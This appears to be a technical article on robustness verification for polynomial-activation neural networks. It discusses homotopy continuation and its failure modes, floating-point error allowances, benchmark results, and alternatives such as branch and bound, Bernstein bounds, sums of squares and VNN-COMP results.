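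Three cubic hidden units can compute this, since x₂² = [(1 + x₂)³ + (1 − x₂)³ − 2]/6. The boundary x₂² = x₁³ has a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. At the test point ξ = (−1, 0), B is 1. Boundary points have x₁ ≥ 0, and their squared distance from ξ is (x₁ + 1)² + x₁³. This is smallest at x₁ = 0, so the nearest point is the cusp and the margin is 1.

The critical system is

x₁ + 1 = −3λx₁²

x₂ = 2λx₂

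x₂² = x₁³.

The second equation requires x₂ = 0 or λ = 1/2. If x₂ = 0, the third equation gives x₁ = 0, and the first becomes 1 = 0. If λ = 1/2, the first becomes

3x₁² + 2x₁ + 2 = 0,

which has no real solution because its discriminant is 4 − 24 = −20. The system therefore has four complex solutions and no real ones. Taken literally, the published algorithm leaves the margin at infinity and certifies every radius. A certificate for a radius of 1.2 would be false, because the input (0.1, 0) is only 1.1 from ξ and B is −0.001 there.

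The count is a warning sign because a generic network of this shape has nine critical points. A verifier that required the count to match the upper bound would not certify.

The remedy is to find singular boundary points separately by solving ∇B = 0 and B = 0 together. Here ∇B = (−3x₁², 2x₂) is zero only at the origin, where B is also zero. Adding the origin to the candidates gives the correct margin of 1. In general, we can solve the n equations ∇B = 0 first and then evaluate B at each solution. With eight inputs and one cubic layer, this takes at most 2⁸ = 256 paths. The equations do not involve the test point, so one calculation per pair of classes covers every test point where the network predicts either class.

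If interval arithmetic can't prove that B is non-zero at one of these points, the verifier should keep the point as a candidate, which can only lower the margin. The search can still miss singular points that are not isolated, such as those on the line where two planes cross. The cusp also solves the rearranged equations ∇B = ρ(x − ξ), with ρ = 0, but it is a triple solution, which the standard tests can't certify.

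Another remedy is to lower the score of class c by a small random amount δ. The boundary moves to B = δ, which is smooth for almost every δ. If B(ξ) > δ, the new boundary lies between ξ and the old one, so its distance from ξ is a lower bound on the margin. With δ = 0.001, the nearest point in the example becomes (−0.1, 0), which is at distance 0.9 and is an ordinary real critical point with λ = −30.

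Training is unlikely to produce an exact cusp, but a boundary that nearly has one can cause the same error. With δ = 10⁻⁹, the nearest point is (−0.001, 0) and its multiplier is about −333,000. A solver that treats such a large value as divergence would drop the only real solution and again certify every radius. In the rearranged equations, the corresponding value is ρ ≈ −0.000003, so the path does not appear to diverge.

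### Test points with infinitely many critical points

Consider a network whose boundary is the circle B(x) = 4 − x₁² − x₂² = 0, and the test point ξ = (0, 0), where the margin is 2. The critical system requires (1 + 2λ)x = 0 and x₁² + x₂² = 4. The first equation holds for every x when λ = −1/2, so every point of the circle is critical and there are no isolated solutions for homotopy continuation to find.

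The outcome then depends on the route that the solver takes. Suppose it has solved the system for the complex test point ξ₀ = (1, i/2) and moves from there to the origin in a straight line. For any test point on this route before the origin, the two critical points are

±2ξ₀ / √(ξ₀·ξ₀) ≈ ±(2.309, 1.155i).

They do not move, because scaling ξ₀ leaves this expression unchanged. At the origin, the solver still has two non-real endpoints. Filtering for real solutions removes both, so the published algorithm would again certify every radius.

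The Jacobian is singular at both endpoints, so neither alpha theory nor Krawczyk's method can certify them. Moving the test point slightly works here too. At (0.001, 0), the critical points are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the margin is 1.999. Subtracting the 0.001 shift gives a certified radius of 1.998 at the origin.

### From exact polynomials to the deployed network

All of these proofs concern a polynomial over the real numbers, but the deployed network evaluates that polynomial in floating-point arithmetic and rounds after almost every operation. Close to the boundary, rounding can reverse two scores that are in the right order when computed exactly.

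The verifier should first check that it has the right polynomial. A floating-point weight is an exact binary fraction, so the stored weights define the polynomial uniquely. Rounding them to six decimal places, converting them to lower precision for deployment or merging batch normalisation into a layer can change the polynomial slightly. The QR factorisation that removes irrelevant input directions also introduces rounding errors, which a rigorous certificate has to include in its error bounds.

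Rounding during evaluation requires the same allowance of 2η as for a converted ReLU network. Here, η bounds the rounding error of each score throughout the ball.

Interval arithmetic can supply η if it follows the deployed operations and rounding rules. Hardware may add numbers in a different order between runs, so the bound has to cover every order that can occur. High-degree activations amplify rounding errors. Cubing a number roughly triples its relative error, so three cubic layers multiply a relative error in the first layer by about 27.

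For the hyperbola network in single precision, each operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The scores stay below about 104 within 0.9 of ξ. Adding up the errors shows that η = 0.0001 is a safe bound. The score difference changes at a rate of about 10 near the closest boundary point, so the allowance of 0.0002 lowers the margin by only about 0.00002.

The same allowance has a much larger effect near a cusp, where the score difference is almost flat. In the example above, it would move the nearest boundary point from the origin to (−0.058, 0) and lower the margin from 1 to about 0.94.

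### A checklist

1. Load the exact deployed weights, and subtract the rounding allowance 2η from the score of class c. Check that c still has the highest score at ξ.
2. For each rival, look for singular boundary points and add them to the candidates, or lower the score of class c a little further to make the boundary smooth.
3. Solve each critical system and certify that the solutions exist and are distinct. If a Jacobian is singular, move ξ and subtract the distance moved from the final margin.
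4. Compare the number of certified solutions with a proven upper bound. If no sharp bound exists, run a trace test, and don't call the result a proof unless the test itself is rigorous.
5. Discard a solution only after proving that it isn't real. Use the lower end of each remaining distance interval.
6. Run an attack, and investigate if it finds a boundary point closer than the computed margin.
7. If any check fails or remains undecided, return "unknown" instead of "certified".

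## Measured results, and when another verifier is the better choice

Alexandr and colleagues tested their verifier on 160 small problems modelled on SoundnessBench and its planted counterexamples. Every network has eight inputs and two classes. They varied the hidden width (6 or 10), the activation (t² or t³) and the radius ε (0.2 or 0.5), and used 20 test points for each of the eight combinations.

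For each combination, they drew 20 points at random from the cube [−1, 1]⁸ and labeled them at random. For ten of the points, they also planted a counterexample by picking a second point in a random direction, at a distance between 0.98ε and ε, and training the network to put it in the other class. Training combined the usual classification loss on the 20 points with a penalty whenever the other class did not lead by at least 0.01 at a counterexample. A verifier that certifies any of these ten points as robust is unsound. The other ten points, which may or may not be robust, are there to expose a verifier that never certifies anything.

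| Width | Activation | ε | Planted cases falsified | Other cases falsified | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | t² | 0.2 | 100% | 60% | 0.045 s |
| 6 | t² | 0.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.055 s |
| 6 | t³ | 0.2 | 100% | 20% | 5.80 s |
| 6 | t³ | 0.5 | 100% | 40% | 5.44 s |
| 10 | t² | 0.2 | 100% | 30% | 0.033 s |
| 10 | t² | 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 0.034 s |
| 10 | t³ | 0.2 | 100% | 30% | 4.61 s |
| 10 | t³ | 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 4.46 s |

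The verifier rejected all 80 planted cases. Of the other 80, it rejected 34 and certified 46. At these mean times, the whole benchmark takes about seven minutes.

No errors in 80 planted cases is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the cases were independent, the true error rate could be as high as 3.7% at the 95% confidence level. The 34 other rejections are easy to confirm because each comes with a boundary point inside the ball. The 46 certificates are correct only if the solver found every critical point that mattered, and Alexandr and colleagues describe no separate check of this.

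The planted counterexamples may also be easier to find than those in SoundnessBench. Alexandr and colleagues neither trained their networks to resist attacks nor discarded the cases that a stronger attack could solve, and they report no attack results. Their benchmark therefore does not show whether the verifier finds counterexamples that an attack would miss.

### Why the wider networks were no slower

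The cubic networks took more than a hundred times as long to verify as the squaring networks. The wider networks were about 20% faster to verify than the narrower ones, although their higher ED degree suggests they would be slower. With one hidden layer, a cubic network has 189 critical points at width 6 and 765 at width 10.

Alexandr and colleagues do not state the number of hidden layers, but the running times make it almost certain that there was only one. Two squaring layers of width 10 would give 13,120 critical points, and a running time of 0.033 seconds would allow only 2.5 microseconds for each.

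The solver may have followed equally many paths for both widths, which could explain why the narrower networks were slower. This is an inference, not a finding of the paper. Alexandr and colleagues describe a start system with the same monomials as the critical system. Such a polyhedral start has 765 paths for both widths unless the solver first removes the irrelevant input directions. At width 6, 576 of these paths lead to no critical point, and diverging paths often need more steps than converging ones.

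Removing the two irrelevant directions before solving would be an easy way to test this. The width-6 networks would then need 189 paths in seven unknowns instead of 765 in nine. If the time per path stayed the same, the mean time would fall from about 5.6 seconds to 1.4. If the mean time hardly changed, the explanation would be wrong.

### What the benchmark leaves untested

Random labels contain no pattern for a network to learn, so the results don't indicate the margins or accuracy of a useful classifier. The benchmark has no real data, and its problems have at most eight inputs and two classes. It also has no deep networks, for which the number of critical points grows fastest.

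Alexandr and colleagues ran no other verifier on the 160 instances and do not name the hardware, so it is unknown whether their method is faster or slower than the alternatives, even on these small networks. The times reported below for other verifiers come from different networks, norms and machines. They can't be used to tell which method is faster, but they show the problem sizes each method has handled.

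### Branch and bound for polynomial networks

Branch and bound computes a lower bound on the score difference B over a box of inputs. If the bound is positive, the box is safe. If not, the algorithm cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each half, while an attack searches for a point where B is negative. If the minimum of B is positive, the boxes eventually become small enough for the bounds to prove it, but if the minimum is exactly zero, the algorithm may never stop.

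The quality of the lower bound decides how many boxes are needed. VPN, the verifier of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, uses a technique called α-convexification. For a box with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, it replaces B with

B(x) + α Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ).

Each product is zero or negative inside the box, so the new function is never above B there. Its Hessian is that of B with 2α added to each diagonal entry. If α is large enough, the function is convex, and ordinary gradient descent finds its minimum, which is a lower bound on B. The two functions differ most at the centre of the box, by α Σ(uᵢ − lᵢ)²/4, so halving every side reduces the largest gap to a quarter.

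To choose α, VPN needs a bound on how negative the eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix can become anywhere in the box. It encloses each entry of the matrix in an interval, then builds a single matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is no greater than that of any matrix with entries in these intervals. For STL10 colour images, which have 27,648 inputs, such a matrix has about 760 million entries. VPN never stores this matrix, because the network's product structure lets VPN multiply it by a vector directly.

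Abad Rocamora and colleagues limit how much each pixel can change, so their set of allowed inputs is a cube. In the table, "possible" is their upper bound on the verified accuracy, and the times appear to be averages per image. DeepT-Fast is an incomplete verifier that they ran on the same problems.

| Dataset | Degree | Change per pixel | Accuracy | Possible | Verified by VPN | VPN time | Verified by DeepT-Fast | DeepT-Fast time |
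|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 0.015 | 98.6% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 50 s | 91.3% | 2.3 s |
| MNIST | 4 | 0.026 | 98.6% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 69 s | 59.7% | 3.7 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1/255 | 63.5% | 44.6% | 44.4% | 136 s | 23.3% | 2.0 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2/255 | 63.5% | 27.5% | 25.4% | 89 s | 1.4% | 0.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1/255 | 62.6% | 46.7% | 45.5% | 275 s | 19.5% | 2.2 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 2/255 | 62.6% | 30.5% | 16.5% | 224 s | 0.5% | 0.5 s |
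| STL10 | 4 | 1/255 | 38.1% | 21.9% | 21.7% | 2,481 s | 14.7% | 26 s |

VPN came close to the upper bound in most rows, but not for the degree-4 CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, where it left 14% of the images undecided. Plain interval bounds verified no images in any row. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that their method does not scale to high degrees. Apart from the MNIST network, the networks are also not very accurate.

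VPN was also compared with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, on degree-2 networks with 16 hidden units. On CIFAR-10 with a change of 1/255, both gave a definite answer for all 460 correctly classified images, in 1.0 second for VPN and 250 seconds for Gurobi. On MNIST with a change of 0.05, VPN took 1.4 seconds and Gurobi 6.3, but VPN left 12 of 961 images undecided at its limit of 60 seconds per rival class, while Gurobi decided all 961. Gurobi ran out of memory on STL10.

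A degree-2 product network has quadratic scores, and a quadratic is easy to minimise over a ball in any dimension, so the one-equation method gives the network's exact Euclidean margin even for thousands of inputs. In the max norm the ball becomes a cube, and minimising a quadratic over a cube is NP-hard.

### Branch and bound for other activations

Most current verifiers replace each activation with one straight line below it and one above. For t² on an interval [l, u], any tangent is a valid lower line, and the chord (l + u)t − lu is the best upper line. The lines for all the units combine into a single linear function of the input that lies below B, and its minimum over a cube or a Euclidean ball has a simple formula.

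We can try this on the hyperbola network, where B = v² − u² − 1 with u = x₁ + 2x₂ and v = 3x₁ + x₂ + 1. Take the square of half-width 0.6 around ξ = (1, 0). There u lies between −0.8 and 2.8, so u² ≤ 2u + 2.24. The tangent to v² at v = 2 gives v² ≥ 4v − 4. Together,

B ≥ (4v − 4) − (2u + 2.24) − 1 = 10x₁ − 3.24.

Since x₁ is at least 0.4, B is at least 0.76 and the square is safe. This proof depends on the choice of tangent. With the tangent at v = 4, the middle of v's range, the lower bound is −4.84, which is too low to prove the square safe. Optimising such choices is the central idea of α-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN.

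The table compares several bounds on this network, before any splitting. The true margin for a square is 0.653.

| Bound | Lower bound on B at half-width 0.6 | Largest half-width certified |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals for u and v | −6.28 | 0.40 |
| Lines, tangent at the midpoint | −4.84 | 0.46 |
| α-convexification, with α chosen as in VPN | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Lines, best tangent | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Bernstein coefficients | 0.92 | 0.65 |
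| True minimum | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Intervals do badly because they allow u and v to take their worst values at the same time, although no single input produces both. The other methods could rank differently on another network.

If the bound is too weak, a verifier can split the inputs or the ranges of the hidden units. Halving each of 784 inputs would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, while halving the range of each of ten hidden units produces at most 1,024 cases. For t² on a range of width w, the gap between the chord and the parallel tangent is w²/4, so halving the range reduces the gap to a quarter of its size.

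According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN handles general nonlinear activations through GenBaB. The tool's description lists ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and trigonometric functions as examples but does not mention powers. Anyone using it on a polynomial network should first check that it supports the activation and gives correct answers on a small case with a known margin.

### Bernstein coefficients

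On an interval, any polynomial is a weighted average of a few numbers called its Bernstein coefficients, with non-negative weights that depend on the input and add up to 1. The polynomial is therefore never below the smallest of these coefficients on that interval. For t² on [l, u], the coefficients are l², lu and u². On [−1, 1] they are 1, −1 and 1, so the lower bound is −1, although the true minimum is 0. Splitting the interval at zero gives coefficients 0, 0 and 1 on [0, 1], and the bound is exact.

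The same construction works for boxes. If the smallest coefficient belongs to a corner of the box, it equals the polynomial's value there, so the bound is exact. This happens for the hyperbola network in the table. In other cases, the error shrinks in proportion to the square of the box width, so Bernstein bounds with splitting give a complete method for cubes. For a Euclidean ball, the verifier can start from the surrounding cube and discard every box that lies entirely outside the ball.

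The difficulty is the number of coefficients. A polynomial of degree D in each of n inputs has (D + 1)ⁿ coefficients on a box. One cubic layer with eight inputs gives 65,536, which is manageable. Two cubic layers give 100 million, and a single squaring layer with 784 inputs gives 3⁷⁸⁴. Removing irrelevant input directions first therefore helps, as it does with homotopy continuation, although it turns a cube into a more complicated shape.

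The alternative is to use Bernstein coefficients for one activation at a time. A cubic unit with input between l and u needs only the four coefficients l³, l²u, lu² and u³. Khedr and Shoukry developed this approach in 2023 for networks they call DeepBern-Nets, whose activations are Bernstein polynomials with trainable coefficients. The amount of computation then grows with the number of units instead of exponentially with the number of inputs. However, like intervals, the bounds lose some information about how units depend on each other.

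### Sums of squares

A sum-of-squares method looks for an algebraic identity that makes robustness obvious. For the hyperbola network and a Euclidean ball of radius 0.9 around ξ, one such identity is

B(x) = 5.65 (0.81 − ‖x − ξ‖²) + q(x), where

q(x) = 13.65x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2.65x₂² − 5.3x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.0735.

The first term is positive inside the ball, and the quadratic q is positive everywhere, with a minimum of about 0.006, so B is positive throughout the ball. Anyone can confirm this by expanding the brackets, without re-solving the original problem. A certificate from homotopy continuation is harder to check because it depends on a complete list of critical points.

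In general, the method looks for polynomials σ₀ and σ₁, each a sum of squares, and the largest number δ such that

B(x) − δ = σ₀(x) + σ₁(x)(ε² − ‖x − ξ‖²).

δ is a lower bound on B over the ball. If we limit the degree of the terms to 2k, where k is the order of the relaxation, we can find them by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem with standard solvers. Every order gives a sound bound, and by a theorem of Putinar the bounds converge to the true minimum as k increases. For one squaring layer, k = 1 gives the exact answer. For other networks, if a given order fails to prove robustness, the network may still be robust.

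The largest matrix in the program has (n + k)!/(n! k!) rows, and 2k must be at least the degree of B.

| Network | Lowest order k | Rows of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 8 inputs, one cubic layer | 2 | 45 |
| 8 inputs, two squaring layers | 2 | 45 |
| 8 inputs, three squaring layers | 4 | 495 |
| 8 inputs, two cubic layers | 5 | 1,287 |
| 784 inputs, one wide cubic layer | 2 | 308,505 |
| 784 inputs, ten cubic units, after removing irrelevant directions | 2 | 66 |

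For two squaring layers with eight inputs, sums of squares uses a matrix with 45 rows at its lowest order, while homotopy continuation tracks 13,120 paths. Sums of squares is therefore attractive to try first, but the lowest order may not be enough, and the matrices grow quickly at higher orders. The solver returns rounded numbers that satisfy the identity only approximately, so a proof requires either an exact rational solution or a bound on the error, which is easiest when δ is well above zero.

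### Symbolic decision procedures

Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Checking robustness at a fixed radius is a problem of this kind. The best-known practical method is cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins published in 1975. It computes exactly, without rounding or tolerances, and needs no special treatment for cusps or infinitely many critical points.

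With one input, the procedure finds the real roots of the polynomials, then tests each root and one point in each interval between them. With two inputs, it first finds the values of x₁ at which the number or order of the solutions for x₂ can change. Neither changes between consecutive values, so the procedure can fix x₁ at one sample value in each interval and solve a problem in x₂ alone. Each additional input requires another round of elimination.

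Each time a variable is eliminated, the degree of the polynomials can square. For a cubic in eight inputs, seven eliminations could in the worst case produce polynomials of degree 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹. Solvers often avoid much of this work, but the method is practical only for a few inputs. Algorithms with a much better worst-case bound exist in theory, and they also rely on computing critical points.

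Symbolic procedures are most useful for checking other verifiers. On a network with two or three inputs, they can give a correct answer to compare with a numerical solver's output, including at the special test points where numerical solvers are least reliable.

### The state of ReLU verification

The 2026 VNN-COMP competition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances, 3,373 of them in the main track. α,β-CROWN won both tracks and solved 3,164 instances (94%) in the main one. Vibecheck, a new tool built by its developers in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the previous year, the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs.

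The networks range from synthetic test networks with about 100 parameters to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Most instances specify a separate range for each input, so their input regions are boxes rather than Euclidean balls. None of the networks described in the report has only polynomial activations. One power engineering benchmark combines quadratic functions with ReLU, sigmoid and trigonometric functions. The results therefore do not show how well these tools would verify polynomial networks.

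The organisers and participants choose instances that fit within the time limits, so a score of 94% also does not mean that ReLU verification is nearly solved. One of the new benchmarks comes from a larger experiment, in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems on six image classifiers trained to be easier to certify. It timed out on 5% of the problems overall, and on 14% for the hardest network.

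An entry called SuperSimple runs an attack, then tries linear bounds, and gives up if neither settles the question. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46% of the main track, without any splitting. Many problems are evidently easy, and trying a fast method first means the slow one is needed only for the rest.

Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and none for Vibecheck. They want tools in the competition to eventually back up robustness claims with proofs that others can check.

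Startup time can distort comparisons of short running times, even when the network and norm are the same. α,β-CROWN took at least 5.6 seconds on trivial networks, and most of that was presumably startup. A fair comparison with homotopy continuation would time many test points in one session and report the startup time separately.

### Choosing a verifier

The one-equation method is the better choice for a network with one squaring layer and a Euclidean radius. It also works for a single layer of learned quadratic or bilinear units and for degree-2 product networks. If the perturbation limit applies to each input separately, a branch-and-bound verifier such as VPN is better. Gurobi is an alternative in that case if the network is small enough to fit in memory.

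Homotopy continuation is most useful for a single cubic layer with few inputs or few hidden units. Its usefulness depends on m, the smaller of these two numbers after irrelevant directions are removed. The benchmark's wide cubic networks took about 6 milliseconds per path, assuming 765 paths. At that rate, the time for one rival class would be as follows.

| m | Paths | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
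| 8 | 765 | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 3,069 | 18 seconds |
| 12 | 12,285 | 1.2 minutes |
| 15 | 98,301 | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 3,145,725 | 5 hours |

These figures are rough and probably too low for large m, because each step takes longer with more unknowns. A ten-class problem multiplies them by nine, and using several processor cores reduces them. Beyond about m = 15, a sum-of-squares relaxation is worth trying first, since its lowest-order matrix has only 231 rows at m = 20.

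Homotopy continuation can handle two squaring layers with eight inputs, taking perhaps a minute or two per rival. At the same rate, three squaring layers would take about 13 hours and two cubic layers about 35 hours. For these and anything larger, branch and bound is the practical option, though it may time out. If the network has few inputs, a wider first layer is not a reason to switch to branch and bound. Homotopy continuation cannot handle a network with hundreds of inputs and a cubic layer of similar width. If the network already uses ReLU, a tool such as α,β-CROWN can verify it directly, so there is no reason to convert it to polynomials just for verification.

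Many users need only a yes or no at a fixed radius, not the margin. An attack is a good first step for them because it may find a counterexample in a fraction of a second. If it doesn't, the next step is to try linear bounds or a low-order sum-of-squares relaxation. If neither gives an answer, branch and bound or, for a small network, homotopy continuation can settle the question. A complete fixed-radius verifier can also approximate the margin by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the margin is known to lie between 0 and 1, ten runs narrow it to an interval of about 0.001. Computing all the critical points is worthwhile when the user needs a more precise value or wants to reuse the solutions for many test points on the same network.
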